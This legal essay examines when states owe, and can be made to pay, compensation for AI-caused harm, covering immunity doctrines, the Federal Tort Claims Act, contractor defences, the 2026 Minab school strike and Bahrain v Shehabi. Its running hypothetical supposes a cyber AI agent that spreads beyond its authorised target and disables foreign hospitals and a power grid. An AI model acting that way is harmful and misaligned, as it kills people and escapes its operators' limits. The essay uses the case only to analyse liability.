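# Holding States Liable for AI Harm: Sovereign Immunity, State Responsibility and the Space Liability Convention

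## How a state can owe compensation, and what can stop it from paying

State liability for AI harm concerns when a government must compensate people or other countries for death, injury or loss that an AI system has caused. The government may run the system itself, pay a company to run it, or merely allow a company to operate it on national territory. Most of the law that decides such claims is older than AI. It consists of each country's rules on suing its own government, the immunity that states have in one another's courts, and the international rules on wrongs between states. Under the general rule of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a state without its consent, either in its own courts or in another country's. An international court also cannot judge a state that has not accepted its authority.

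A state can therefore owe compensation that no one can collect. It can also cause enormous harm and owe nothing, if it broke no duty and no rule requires it to pay anyway.

### An example: the agent that spreads

An invented case makes the rules easier to follow. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one, conducts cyber operations from State A. It spreads beyond its target and disables hospitals and a power grid in State B. Two thousand people die, and the losses come to $100 billion. The case has three versions, which differ only in who runs the agent:

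- Version 1: an agency of State A runs it.
- Version 2: a company runs it under a contract with State A's government.
- Version 3: a company with no tie to the government runs it.

Suppose the company in versions 2 and 3 has $20 billion. Victims who sued it and won on every point would recover $20 billion of their $100 billion in losses. The uncompensated $80 billion is the practical reason for seeking payment from State A, even in version 3, where State A did nothing except let the company operate.

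### Three bodies of law

Victims can first bring an ordinary compensation claim against State A's government in State A's courts, under its own law. The obstacle is government immunity, which protects a state from suit in its own courts except where its law allows the suit. State A can largely decide how much of that protection to give up.

Victims in State B would usually rather sue at home, where the damage happened and the witnesses live. They would then rely on State B's law, and State A would invoke state immunity, its protection from the courts of other states. Immunity from jurisdiction stops a foreign court from hearing the case. A separate immunity from execution stops the court from seizing state property to satisfy a judgment, so a claimant who wins may still collect nothing.

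International law offers a different kind of claim, which State B brings against State A. Victims generally depend on their own government to take up their losses. The rules of state responsibility determine when a state has broken an international obligation and what it then owes. The standard statement of these rules is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that works on codifying international law. State A is responsible if the conduct is attributable to it, meaning that international law treats the conduct as the state's own, and if the conduct breaches an obligation that bound State A at the time. A responsible state owes reparation, which can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, or acknowledging the wrong.

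A claimant has to find the obligations in treaties or custom, because the articles do not contain them. That may not be easy in a case involving a runaway AI agent.

The three versions differ on attribution. Under the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), an unofficial text of the same articles, an agency is an organ of the state, and its conduct counts as State A's even if it exceeded its instructions. A contractor's conduct counts if State A's law gave the company governmental powers and the company was using them, or if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A contract alone does not obviously meet either test. In version 3, the company's conduct does not count as State A's unless State A later acknowledges and adopts it.

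State B would then have to complain about State A's own failure to act, which can be enough to make State A responsible. The International Law Commission cites the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did not warn other states.

An act can be lawful under a state's own law but unlawful under international law, or the reverse. Suppose State A's legislature authorised the operation by statute and shielded the agency from every lawsuit. Victims would get nothing in State A's courts, but State A could still be responsible to State B. As the Commission explains, a state cannot avoid responsibility by showing that its own law permitted or even required the act. Conversely, if the agency breached State A's surveillance law by running the agent, that alone would not breach any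 obligation to State B.

### Immunity as a procedural bar

When a court upholds immunity, the case ends before anyone decides whether the defendant acted lawfully. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), a dispute between Germany and Italy. Italian courts had allowed claims against Germany over massacres, deportations and forced labour in 1943–45. Germany admitted that these acts were unlawful, but the Court held that Italy still had to respect Germany's immunity.

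The Court reasoned that a judge has to settle immunity first, because it determines whether one state's courts may hear a case against another. The judge can decide whether the acts were lawful only by hearing the case. A finding of immunity therefore does not mean that the acts were lawful, and the Court called immunity "entirely separate" from whether the state is responsible and owes reparation.

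Italy also argued that Germany had forfeited its immunity because the victims had no other way to obtain compensation. The Court found nothing in national statutes, court decisions or treaties that made immunity depend on whether victims had another way to obtain compensation. In 2001 Germany had refused to compensate Italian soldiers used as forced labourers on the ground that they had been entitled to prisoner-of-war status, which Nazi Germany had denied most of them. The Court expressed surprise and regret at this refusal. It accepted that immunity might leave victims without a judicial remedy and suggested further negotiation between the two governments.

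If someone injured in State B sues State A there, the court must dismiss the case unless an exception to immunity applies, even if State A admits everything. But any debt remains after the dismissal, and governments sometimes settle debts that no court could enforce. Germany paid Italy under two 1961 agreements and paid some deported forced labourers under a law of 2000, though Italy maintained that large numbers of victims received nothing.

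### Fault-based, strict and absolute liability

Whether State A owes anything depends heavily on how much fault the applicable rule requires. *Standards of Liability* (Craik, Davenport and Mackenzie, 2023) distinguishes the standards in the table below, and the last column applies them to the example.

| Standard | What the claimant must prove | Defences | If the agent escaped despite every reasonable precaution |
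|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based | Fault, usually a failure to take proper care, and that it caused the harm | Proper care is a complete answer | The defendant pays nothing |
| Strict | That the activity caused the harm | Some, such as an act of war, a natural disaster, or the fault of a third party or the victim | The defendant pays unless a defence applies |
| Absolute | That the activity caused the harm | None, or very few | The defendant almost always pays |

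A state's general duty to prevent harm across its borders is fault-based. This duty of due diligence requires the state to take reasonably available measures to prevent harm, but not to guarantee that none occurs. If State A in version 3 had sensible rules for cyber agents and enforced them, it would probably have met this duty, whatever happened to the hospitals.

The International Law Commission adds that state responsibility has no general requirement of fault, a qualification that matters more for version 1. Each obligation sets its own standard. Some are breached only if the state acted with intent, as with the ban on genocide, and others only if it failed to exercise diligence. Where the obligation contains no mental element, only the act counts, so State A could not defend itself by showing that it never meant to hit a hospital.

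The case for dropping the fault requirement is strongest for new and dangerous technologies. Craik and colleagues trace one version of it to the legal scholar Goldie, who had nuclear power and space activities in mind. When nobody can foresee how a technology will fail, it is hard to define reasonable care, and even harder for an injured outsider to prove its absence. Goldie also thought it unfair for one state to expose another to a risk that the other never accepted. Both points apply fairly easily to State B, but they do not settle how dangerous an activity must be before strict liability is appropriate. Craik and colleagues find no general answer in international law. They think the choice in each sector depends more on what states and industry prefer than on any principled measure of risk.

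In environmental treaties, states have tended to make companies that run risky activities strictly liable, while accepting liability themselves only for wrongful conduct. The 1972 Space Liability Convention is an exception. Under it, launching states accept absolute liability for damage their space objects cause on the ground, according to ECOLEX's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*.

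The International Law Commission followed the usual pattern when it turned to harm from lawful activities. Its 2001 articles cover only wrongful acts, so any duty to pay for the consequences of lawful conduct has to come from a separate rule. In 2006 it proposed a set of such rules, which appear in the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006). They apply to activities that carry a risk of significant harm, and they ask each state to do the following:

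- make the operator liable without proof of fault;
- require the operator to hold insurance or other financial security;
- where appropriate, require an industry-wide fund;
- ensure that additional money is available if all this falls short.

In version 3 the company would pay first, and State A would have to make sure more money was found for the victims. However, the principles are only recommendations, and the "adequate" compensation they recommend need not be the full $100 billion. Their list of damage includes deaths, injuries and property damage but does not mention business lost in a power cut, which could be a large part of the losses.

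### Unable to pay, or impossible to compel

Economists call a party in the company's position judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay in full the amount for which a court finds it liable (Shavell, 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*). Shavell was concerned more with what happens before the accident than with the unpaid victim. Someone with $30,000 has no more to fear from a $100,000 liability than from a $30,000 one, because either would take everything.

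The same is true of a company with $20 billion that might do $100 billion of harm. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand each year, the expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company's expected payment is only $20 million. A company that looked only at its own finances would turn down a safeguard that cost $50 million a year and removed the risk, even though the safeguard would be well worth having for everyone else. Insurance does not easily solve this problem, because four-fifths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the company would never have borne.

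A state can usually pay a large claim, because it can tax, borrow, and spread a settlement over decades. Some small states could not raise $100 billion, which is more than their yearly output. A large state could, but there may be no way to make it pay.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish an injurer who lacks the money to pay from a "disappearing defendant", who escapes liability because nobody identifies or catches them. Earlier writers had used the terms for these two cases interchangeably. State A might be a disappearing defendant if State B could not prove where the agent came from. Perhaps more often, everyone would know what State A had done, but State B would have difficulty finding a court with authority over State A and property that the court could reach.

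Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan observe that injurers of both kinds expect to pay less than the harm they cause and may therefore take less care. It makes sense, then, to use "judgment-proof" more broadly than Shavell does, for anyone whom the law cannot make pay in full, whatever the reason. Governments may also respond to liability differently from companies. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, expects the prospect of liability to have little influence on officials even where a government has waived its immunity.

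### The barriers a claim must pass

The barriers a claim faces depend on where it starts. Of the barriers below, a suit in State A's courts faces the first, a suit in State B's courts faces the second and then the third, and a claim by State B's government faces the last two.

1. **Government immunity.** Victims who sue in State A need a law of State A that permits the suit.
2. **Immunity from jurisdiction.** Victims who sue in State B need an exception to State A's immunity. The most promising is the territorial tort exception, which allows suits for injury or property damage that results from an act in the country where the court sits. The people running the agent may never have left State A, which makes the fit doubtful.
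3. **Immunity from execution.** Victims who win in State B must then find property of State A that a court is free to seize.
4. **Breach and attribution.** State B must identify an international obligation that State A broke, and show that the conduct which broke it was State A's own.
5. **A court, causation and an amount.** State B needs a court or tribunal whose authority State A has accepted. It must then prove that the agent caused the deaths and losses, and put a figure on them. The first of these steps can end a claim by itself. In the case between Germany and Italy, Italy asked the International Court of Justice to rule on the reparation that Germany owed to Italian victims, and the Court dismissed the request because it fell outside its jurisdiction.

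## Suing a government in its own courts

Suppose State A is the United States. Congress waived part of the federal government's immunity by statute in 1946, and American judges have been working out the extent of that waiver ever since. The US armed forces now use AI to help find targets, so these questions already matter to real victims.

### What the Federal Tort Claims Act allows

Before 1946, a person injured by a careless federal employee could do little except ask Congress for a private bill, a law that pays one named claimant. Contino and Kuersten (2023) report in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, a guide for members of Congress, that these bills took up a lot of legislators' time and that many people thought the system unjust. The 1946 Act replaced private bills for many claims by allowing suits against the United States for torts, civil wrongs such as negligence, that federal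 employees commit in the course of their work. The government is liable roughly as a private person would be.

The claimant generally cannot sue the employee instead. If the employee was acting within the scope of the job, the United States replaces the employee as defendant, and the employee remains immune even if an exception in the Act defeats the claim.

A claimant must first take the claim to the agency concerned, normally within two years, and state the sum demanded, which gives the agency a chance to settle. If the agency refuses or does nothing for six months, the claimant can sue in federal court, where a judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

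Collecting a judgment is easier than winning one. The Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation, pays successful claims without a new vote in Congress. Contino and Kuersten put payments under the Act at about $525 million in the 2022 fiscal year, and one appeals court upheld an award of more than $100 million to men wrongly imprisoned through FBI misconduct. The $100 billion of losses in the example would equal about 190 years of payments at the 2022 rate.

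One reason is that the Act covers only "negligent or wrongful" conduct, which rules out strict liability. The Supreme Court took this view in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), after two ships carrying ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded at Texas City in April 1947 and killed more than 500 people. The fertiliser came from a federal programme to help occupied countries grow food. The victims argued that the government should pay simply because the material was so dangerous, but the Court rejected this argument and their other claims by four votes to three. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about damage from the sonic booms of military aircraft, it confirmed that the Act excludes strict liability even for ultrahazardous activities.

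A private company that ran an equally dangerous activity might have to pay for harm it caused without being at fault. But if the agent in version 1 escaped despite every reasonable precaution, the government agency that ran it would owe nothing under the Act, even if State A's ordinary law treated such agents like explosives.

The Act also requires a negligent or wrongful act by an *employee*, and an AI agent is not one. Victims would have to find a mistake by the people who designed, tested, approved or supervised it. That may be hard when no person chose or foresaw the harmful step.

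### Decisions that involve policy

Even proof of negligence is often not enough, because the discretionary function exception preserves immunity for claims based on an employee's exercise of judgment, even if the employee abused that judgment. The *Dalehite* majority applied it to both the decision to run the fertiliser programme and the choices about how to bag and label the product. Contino and Kuersten note that the government has since used it to defeat claims over asbestos, Agent Orange, HIV and radiation, including the claims over nuclear-test fallout in *Allen v. United States*.

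The Supreme Court set out the current two-step test in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). A court first asks whether the employee had a choice. There is none if a federal statute, regulation or policy prescribed a specific course of action. If there was a choice, the court asks whether it was the kind that involves public policy, such as weighing safety against cost. The exception applies only if both answers are yes. In *Berkovitz*, a baby had caught polio from a vaccine, and the family alleged that officials had licensed it without first receiving test data that the regulations required. The Court let the suit continue because officials had no discretion to skip a mandatory step.

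In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court read the exception more broadly than many claimants had hoped. Federal regulators had involved themselves in the daily running of a struggling savings institution, and a shareholder blamed them for its losses. The Court held that the exception can cover routine operational decisions as well as high-level planning. It also held that the exception depends on whether a decision is open to policy analysis, regardless of what the official was actually thinking. Careless driving on government business remains outside the exception because it involves no policy judgment.

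No case about an AI model is needed to see roughly how this would work:

| Conduct by agency staff | Was there a choice? | Did it involve policy? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| They train a cyber agent despite known risks | Yes | Yes, security against public safety | Immunity |
| They deploy it after two weeks of testing instead of eight, and no rule fixes the period | Yes | Yes, speed against risk | Immunity |
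| They skip a containment test that a binding federal rule requires | No | Does not arise | The suit can continue |
| They mistype the list of networks that the agent may enter | Yes, loosely speaking | No | The suit can probably continue |

Many disputes would fall between the second row and the last. If the agent escaped because engineers gave it broad network access, victims would call that a blunder, and the government would call it a trade-off between containment and the operation's success. *Gaubert* favours the government here, because almost any engineering choice can be described afterwards as a trade-off.

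Internal rules would therefore matter a lot, but only if they were specific. Contino and Kuersten explain that a few mandatory phrases do not turn guidelines into a binding directive, and that state law cannot remove a federal employee's discretion. A state's AI safety statute would not help the victims at this step. Agencies also have an awkward incentive to keep their rules vague. An agency that writes "staff must complete this test" exposes itself to lawsuits when staff do not, while one that writes "staff should consider appropriate testing" mostly keeps its immunity.

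### War, foreign territory and secrets

The Act separately excludes claims that arise from the combatant activities of the armed forces "during time of war". The closest precedent for a targeting system is *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, about Iran Air Flight 655. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the computerised Aegis air defence system, mistook the airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The victims' families sued the United States for negligence and the makers of Aegis for defective design, and lost against both.

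Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the court thought that an organised series of hostile encounters on a significant scale with another country's forces was enough. The exception applied whether or not the crew had been careful. The Ninth Circuit thought Congress did not want troops to worry about lawsuits while making life-or-death decisions. It also saw little sense in compensating the victims of negligence when war produces so many other innocent victims. The court said the exception applied whether the missiles "turn out to be 'smart' or dumb". On that reasoning, it would still apply if an AI system made the targeting error.

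A cyber operation in peacetime might not meet this test, which would help the victims in version 1. But the exclusion for claims "arising in a foreign country" would still bar their claims. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court held that this exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if officials made the wrongful decision in the United States. The 2,000 people in the example died in State B, so their families would have no claim under the Act, even if every engineer and commander involved worked in State A. If the agent had also disabled a hospital in Ohio, families there could avoid this particular exclusion.

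They would then need evidence, much of which would be classified. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold information if disclosure would endanger national security. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), was also a suit under the Act. The widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash wanted the Air Force's accident report, and the Supreme Court upheld the government's refusal to produce it. Families in Ohio would want the agent's instructions, its test results and the logs of what it did. Without these they may be unable to show that anyone was negligent, and a court can dismiss a case that cannot proceed without the secret material.

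Judges sometimes also decline military cases because they raise a "political question", one that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. Courts disagree about which cases this covers. The Ninth Circuit held that the Flight 655 families' suit did not raise a political question, mainly because they wanted only money, but then dismissed it on immunity grounds. By contrast, an appeals court in Washington refused to judge the decision to bomb a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, as Just Security's *Can the U.S. Government Be Sued for Wrongful Death* recounts.

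### When a contractor shares the protection

In version 2, a company runs the agent for the government. The Act does not make the United States liable for the negligence of independent contractors, so the obvious defendant is the company, with its $20 billion. Private companies do not have sovereign immunity, but they have two related defences, both of which the Supreme Court limited in 2026.

*Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940) concerned a contractor that built dikes on the Missouri River under military orders and washed away part of a neighbour's land. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for carrying out work that the government had validly authorised. *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) extended similar protection to equipment suppliers, after a Marine pilot drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outward. A manufacturer has a defence if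 the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of the dangers.

Lower courts had gone further in shielding contractors in war zones, until the U.S. Supreme Court stopped them in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. The Army mainly blamed Fluor, which had failed to escort him around the base and had let him borrow tools that he used to build the bomb. Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries, sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts held that federal law displaced any such claim where a contractor was integrated into combat activities under military command.

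The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Thomas wrote that no statute barred the suit, and that the combatant activities exception protects the government, not its contractors. *Boyle* protects a contractor when the government told it to do what the claimant complains of. Here, the military had allegedly told Fluor to do the opposite. Thomas compared the contract to one that specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but leaves its construction to the manufacturer, who can easily comply with both the contract and ordinary safety law. The Court allowed Hencely's case to continue but did not find Fluor negligent.

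Justice Alito, in dissent, thought the trial would inevitably examine military decisions, because Fluor planned to blame the Army for letting a former Taliban member onto the base. Jurors might hear commanders cross-examined about wartime strategy. This serious worry would be at least as strong in a case about a classified cyber agent.

The other decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026), was about when a contractor can appeal. Immigration detainees had sued the company that runs a detention centre in Aurora, Colorado, over their work there. GEO relied on *Yearsley*, lost on that point before trial, and wanted to appeal immediately. All nine justices agreed that it could not. *Yearsley* is a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued, so a company has to wait for a final judgment to appeal. The law firm FBT Gibbons notes in *A Shield, Not an Escape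 Hatch* that the federal government supported the detainees against its own contractor. If a company in version 2 lost this argument early, it would have to hand over documents and face trial, which usually makes settlement more attractive.

The company's protection would depend on what State A ordered. If officials specified that the agent should copy itself from network to network, and the company warned them that it might not stop, the company has a good defence. If they asked only for a tool that could disable a certain target, and the company chose how to contain it, the contract looks more like the one for the air conditioner. An ordinary commercial model would probably get little protection, because the majority in *Hencely* said *Boyle* would generally not cover stock equipment. It is also hard to see how anyone could approve "precise specifications" for behaviour a model learned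 in training.

As a result, the more closely the government directed the harmful conduct, the less victims can recover, because the company has a defence and the government has immunity. If the company departed from its instructions, victims can sue it, and the government may bear some of the cost indirectly through contract prices. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence companies were likely to reconsider their contract prices after *Hencely*.

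### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state media report that relies on Iranian state media, puts the death toll at 168, including 123 children. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from the German technology site heise online, puts it at more than 160. The US administration was still silent about the strike four months later, according to WDBO's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

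US forces relied heavily on AI in the campaign. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets, supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Maven's role in this particular strike is disputed. The analysis described by heise online points to outdated data and the military's procedure for moving from a target to a strike, and suggests that a chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude did not play a decisive part. *Newsweek* cites press reports in which US officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The AI Incident Database's *Palantir* page lists the case as involving a system "reportedly implicated" in the strike.

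Palantir denies responsibility and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outlook India*'s *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to *The Next Web*'s *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

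The Iranian government says it has submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries* (2026), an Iranian state media report. Iran's vice-president for legal affairs said that some of the proceedings had begun and that others were still being registered, as the Serbian news site Naslovi.net reported in *Iran pokrenuo pravne postupke u SAD i četiri evropske zemlje* (2026). A civil court in Tehran has also heard testimony from bereaved families, according to Press TV's *‘They never came home’* (2026). In Tehran and in Europe, the United States can invoke state immunity. In an American court it would rely on government immunity, and the families' options there are poor:

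- **A claim against the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act** would almost certainly fail. The children died in a foreign country, and the strike was a combatant activity in a conflict much larger than the naval clashes of 1988.
- **A claim under admiralty law** is not available for a school on land. It is the route chosen by relatives of two Trinidadian men killed in a US strike on a boat in October 2025. They rely on a statute about deaths on the high seas, as OPB reports in *Families of killed men file first U.S. federal lawsuit* (2026), and on a separate waiver of immunity for maritime claims. That waiver does not itself contain the exceptions for policy decisions or combat, although Just Security expects the government to argue that judges should read them in.
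- **A claim under the Alien Tort Statute**, which lets foreigners sue over certain violations of international law, would not get past immunity either, because the statute does not waive it.
- **A claim against the officers involved** would probably become a claim against the United States and then fail for the same reasons.
- **A claim against Palantir or another supplier** has the best chance of a hearing, though not necessarily of success.

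In *Koohi*, the Ninth Circuit protected the makers of Aegis, holding that neither the United States nor its contractors owed a duty of care to people against whom the military directed force. Such broad protection is harder to defend after *Hencely*, which makes it depend on whether the challenged conduct was really the military's own. However, the *Hencely* majority did not discuss *Koohi*, and choosing a target is much closer to a military decision than supervising a worker at a base.

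The families would do best to identify a fault that the military neither ordered nor approved, such as software that presented old records as current. They would also have to prove that this fault caused the strike. If the real problem was that the military supplied outdated intelligence, the fault lies mainly with the military, which the families cannot sue.

The government could still choose to pay. After Flight 655, the United States gave money to the passengers' estates without acknowledging any wrongdoing, as a concurring judge noted in *Koohi*. This was an ex gratia payment, made without admitting a legal duty to pay.

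### Britain and China

Britain's Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the government liable for the torts of its servants and agents much as a private adult would be, without a general exception for discretionary decisions. In cases about policy, British judges mainly ask whether officials owed the victim a duty of care. They also recognise "combat immunity", but in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013) the UK Supreme Court refused to extend it automatically to decisions about equipment and training taken well before a battle. Soldiers' families could therefore pursue claims that the ministry had sent troops out with inadequate equipment. A similar claim about an untested targeting system might proceed in a British court, though it would fail in an American one. A separate doctrine bars some claims by foreign victims over acts of state abroad.

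China's State Compensation Law, in force since 1995, requires the state to pay for a list of unlawful acts by administrative bodies, police, prosecutors, courts and prisons, such as wrongful detention or the unlawful use of weapons. The list does not include military operations. Compensation for a death is based on 20 times the national average annual wage, which avoids arguments about the amount but may fall well below the actual loss. Foreigners can claim, although China may restrict their rights if their own country restricts those of Chinese citizens.

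### The case for government immunity

Defenders of immunity in the United States appeal to the separation of powers. They argue that elected officials should decide how much risk to accept for a public purpose, and that a judge who awards damages over such a decision is in effect making it again. In their view, courts are good at settling particular disputes but not well equipped to set policy on vaccines, let alone on military AI. They also argue that fear of lawsuits could lead officials to choose whatever exposes the government to the least liability, even if another choice would be better for the public, and that taxpayers fund every award.

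The argument about public money seems the weakest. Refusing compensation leaves the loss with the victims when the government could have spread it over millions of taxpayers. The $525 million paid in 2022 was less than 0.01% of federal spending, although the figure would be higher without the exceptions.

The separation of powers argument is better, but critics think the courts have taken it too far. Justice Jackson wrote in his *Dalehite* dissent that the old rule "the king can do no wrong" had merely become "The King can do only little wrongs." The government compensates a pedestrian hit by a postal van but not the victims of a programme that destroys a port, because large programmes involve more policy. Critics can also draw on the Ninth Circuit's point in *Koohi* that damages interfere with government much less than an order to stop an operation would, since the government can carry on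 with the operation and pay for the harm.

Concern about overcautious officials is more convincing for a crew with minutes to identify an aircraft than for an agency with months to test a model before deploying it, so the British distinction in *Smith* seems sensible for AI. Contino and Kuersten note that some members of Congress have proposed widening the government's liability. In the meantime, Congress can pay victims by special statute, as it did in 1955 for the Texas City victims, who eventually received about $17 million. By then they had waited eight years, and unlike foreign victims, they had representatives in Congress to take up their cause.

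## Suing a foreign state: immunity from jurisdiction

Families who sue State A in State B's courts avoid State A's own rules on claims against its government, including any exclusion for injuries abroad, but they face state immunity. A century ago, that would have ended nearly any case in many countries, because their courts gave foreign states absolute immunity on the principle that one sovereign could not judge another. This applied to disputes over unpaid bills as well as wars.

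### Sovereign and commercial acts

Absolute immunity became harder to defend as governments went into business. A supplier who shipped cement to a foreign ministry could not sue it for payment. Courts and legislatures gradually moved to restrictive immunity, which protects what a state does with its sovereign authority but not what a private person could also do, such as buying goods or running a railway. The US government adopted restrictive immunity in 1952, and Congress wrote it into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. Britain followed with the State Immunity Act 1978. Russia and China kept absolute immunity until they passed laws in 2015 and 2023, respectively.

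*The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (Lloyd-Jones, Hamblen and Simler, 2026), a UK Supreme Court decision, surveys this law in detail. Two of the five judges dissented, and one of them, Lord Leggatt, used older European cases to illustrate the line between sovereign and private acts. A German court allowed a claim against Denmark for careless driving of a bus that its state railway owned. An Austrian court allowed a claim over a car carrying mail for the US embassy, because driving on public roads is a private activity even on official business. But another German court upheld Britain's immunity after British officers sent a haulage contractor into the Soviet zone to collect military equipment and Soviet soldiers held him captive for months.

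American courts look at the nature of a state's act and ignore its purpose, so they treat a government's purchase of boots for its army as an ordinary purchase. Chinese courts consider both, which probably protects foreign states more.

Hacking by an intelligence agency is a sovereign act under either approach. Both sides accepted this in *Shehabi*, and in 2020 an American appeals court took the same view of alleged Qatari hacking. Victims in version 1 therefore cannot rely on the commercial activity exception and need the territorial tort exception.

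### Five versions of the tort exception

The territorial tort exception began with car accidents, where an insurer would often pay anyway. The main statutes and treaties no longer confine it to private acts, but they differ on how much has to happen in the country where the court sits.

| Law | Status | Harm covered | Where the act must happen | Must the person responsible be there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
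| US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act 1976 | In force | Death, injury, damage to or loss of property | Entirely in the US, according to the courts | In practice, usually yes |
| UK State Immunity Act 1978, section 5 | In force | Death, injury, damage to or loss of tangible property | At least one act that caused the harm must be in the UK | No, since *Shehabi* |
| European Convention on State Immunity 1972, Article 11 | In force among eight states, including the UK | Injury, damage to tangible property | In the country where the court sits | Yes |
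| UN Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities 2004, Article 12 | Not in force in July 2026, with 25 of the 30 ratifications needed | Death, injury, damage to or loss of tangible property | At least partly in that country | Yes |
| China's Foreign State Immunity Law 2023, Article 9 | In force since January 2024 | Death, injury, damage to movable or immovable property | In China | Not stated |

The two conventions would defeat the claim in version 1, because nobody from State A's agency was in State B. The International Law Commission, which drafted the UN text, deliberately excluded such claims because it wanted governments to settle cross-border damage between themselves under international law. Its commentary excludes shots fired across a border and exports of explosives or dangerous substances that cause damage by accident. An AI agent that escapes from State A and shuts down hospitals in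 State B looks a lot like such an export.

Australia told the Commission that the presence requirement was unnecessary, and West Germany warned that readers might wrongly infer immunity for all cross-border harm, but the requirement stayed in.

China's law is harder to interpret. It covers damage that a foreign state's "relevant act" causes in Chinese territory, without specifying where the person responsible must be. Lord Leggatt saw no reason to think that it covers acts by someone abroad. The law also lets China reduce a foreign state's immunity if that state gives China less immunity than Chinese law would. So if British courts heard claims over Chinese cyber operations, Britain might face similar claims in Chinese courts.

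### Armed conflict and grave violations

In Germany's 2012 case against Italy, the International Court of Justice held that a state keeps its immunity for deaths, injuries and damage that its armed forces, or state bodies working with them, cause on another state's territory while conducting an armed conflict. The court did not decide whether customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states generally, contains a tort exception for other sovereign acts.

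Italy also argued that some crimes are too grave for immunity. Germany had breached peremptory norms, rules so basic that no state may depart from them, and Italy said these must prevail over an ordinary rule like immunity. The International Court of Justice saw no conflict between the two, because immunity is only a procedural bar. It also worried that a claimant could defeat immunity just by alleging a grave enough crime, before anyone had examined the evidence. Italy lost by twelve votes to three, but two years later its own Constitutional Court refused to give effect to this part of the ruling.

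The strike on the school in Minab closely fits this holding. A court in Tehran would be in the state where the children died, but foreign armed forces caused the harm during an armed conflict, so the United States would be entitled to immunity there even if a war crime were proved. Iranian courts may not respect that immunity, as they have given judgments against the United States for years, partly in response to American judgments against Iran. A claim in a European court would be less likely to succeed, because neither the strike nor the deaths happened on European territory.

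If State A launched the agent in peacetime, this holding would not apply, and the outcome would depend much more on the law of the country where the victims sued.

### *Bahrain v Shehabi*

Saeed Shehabi, a journalist, and Moosa Mohammed, a photographer, are Bahraini opposition activists who live in Britain. They allege that from about September 2011 people acting for Bahrain infected their computers with FinSpy, spyware that can copy files, intercept messages and switch on a camera or microphone. The operators were probably outside Britain, and their control server was in Bahrain. The two men learned of the surveillance in August 2014 and claim that the discovery caused them psychiatric injury. Bahrain denies the allegations, but the courts assumed they were true to decide on immunity first.

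Section 5 removes immunity for injury "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom". Bahrain argued that its agents had acted only at their computers abroad. On 27 July 2026 the Supreme Court rejected that argument by three votes to two.

Lloyd-Jones and colleagues began with the word "an", which they read to mean that one act in Britain is enough if it was a legal cause of the injury, even if other causes lie abroad or a different act set events in motion. They found no requirement that the person responsible be in Britain. Article 11 of the European Convention contains that requirement, and Parliament had the Convention in front of it in 1978, so the judges thought it inconceivable that Parliament had left the requirement out by accident.

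The majority also refused to limit "act" to human bodily movements. In their view, the word covers acts by "mechanical, electrical or other automated or remote means", and its natural meaning "does not distinguish between human and non-human agency". The claimants had listed ten kinds of act on their computers in England, such as overwriting parts of a hard disk, recording keystrokes and sending out stolen files. The majority thought it was artificial to call all of these mere effects of typing in Bahrain.

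Their best argument concerns the consequences of Bahrain's reading. Bahrain accepted that a state has no immunity if its agents come to London and murder someone, as in the polonium poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko. But under its reading, the state would be immune if an official abroad used a drone to plant a bomb, or killed patients by hacking National Health Service computers.

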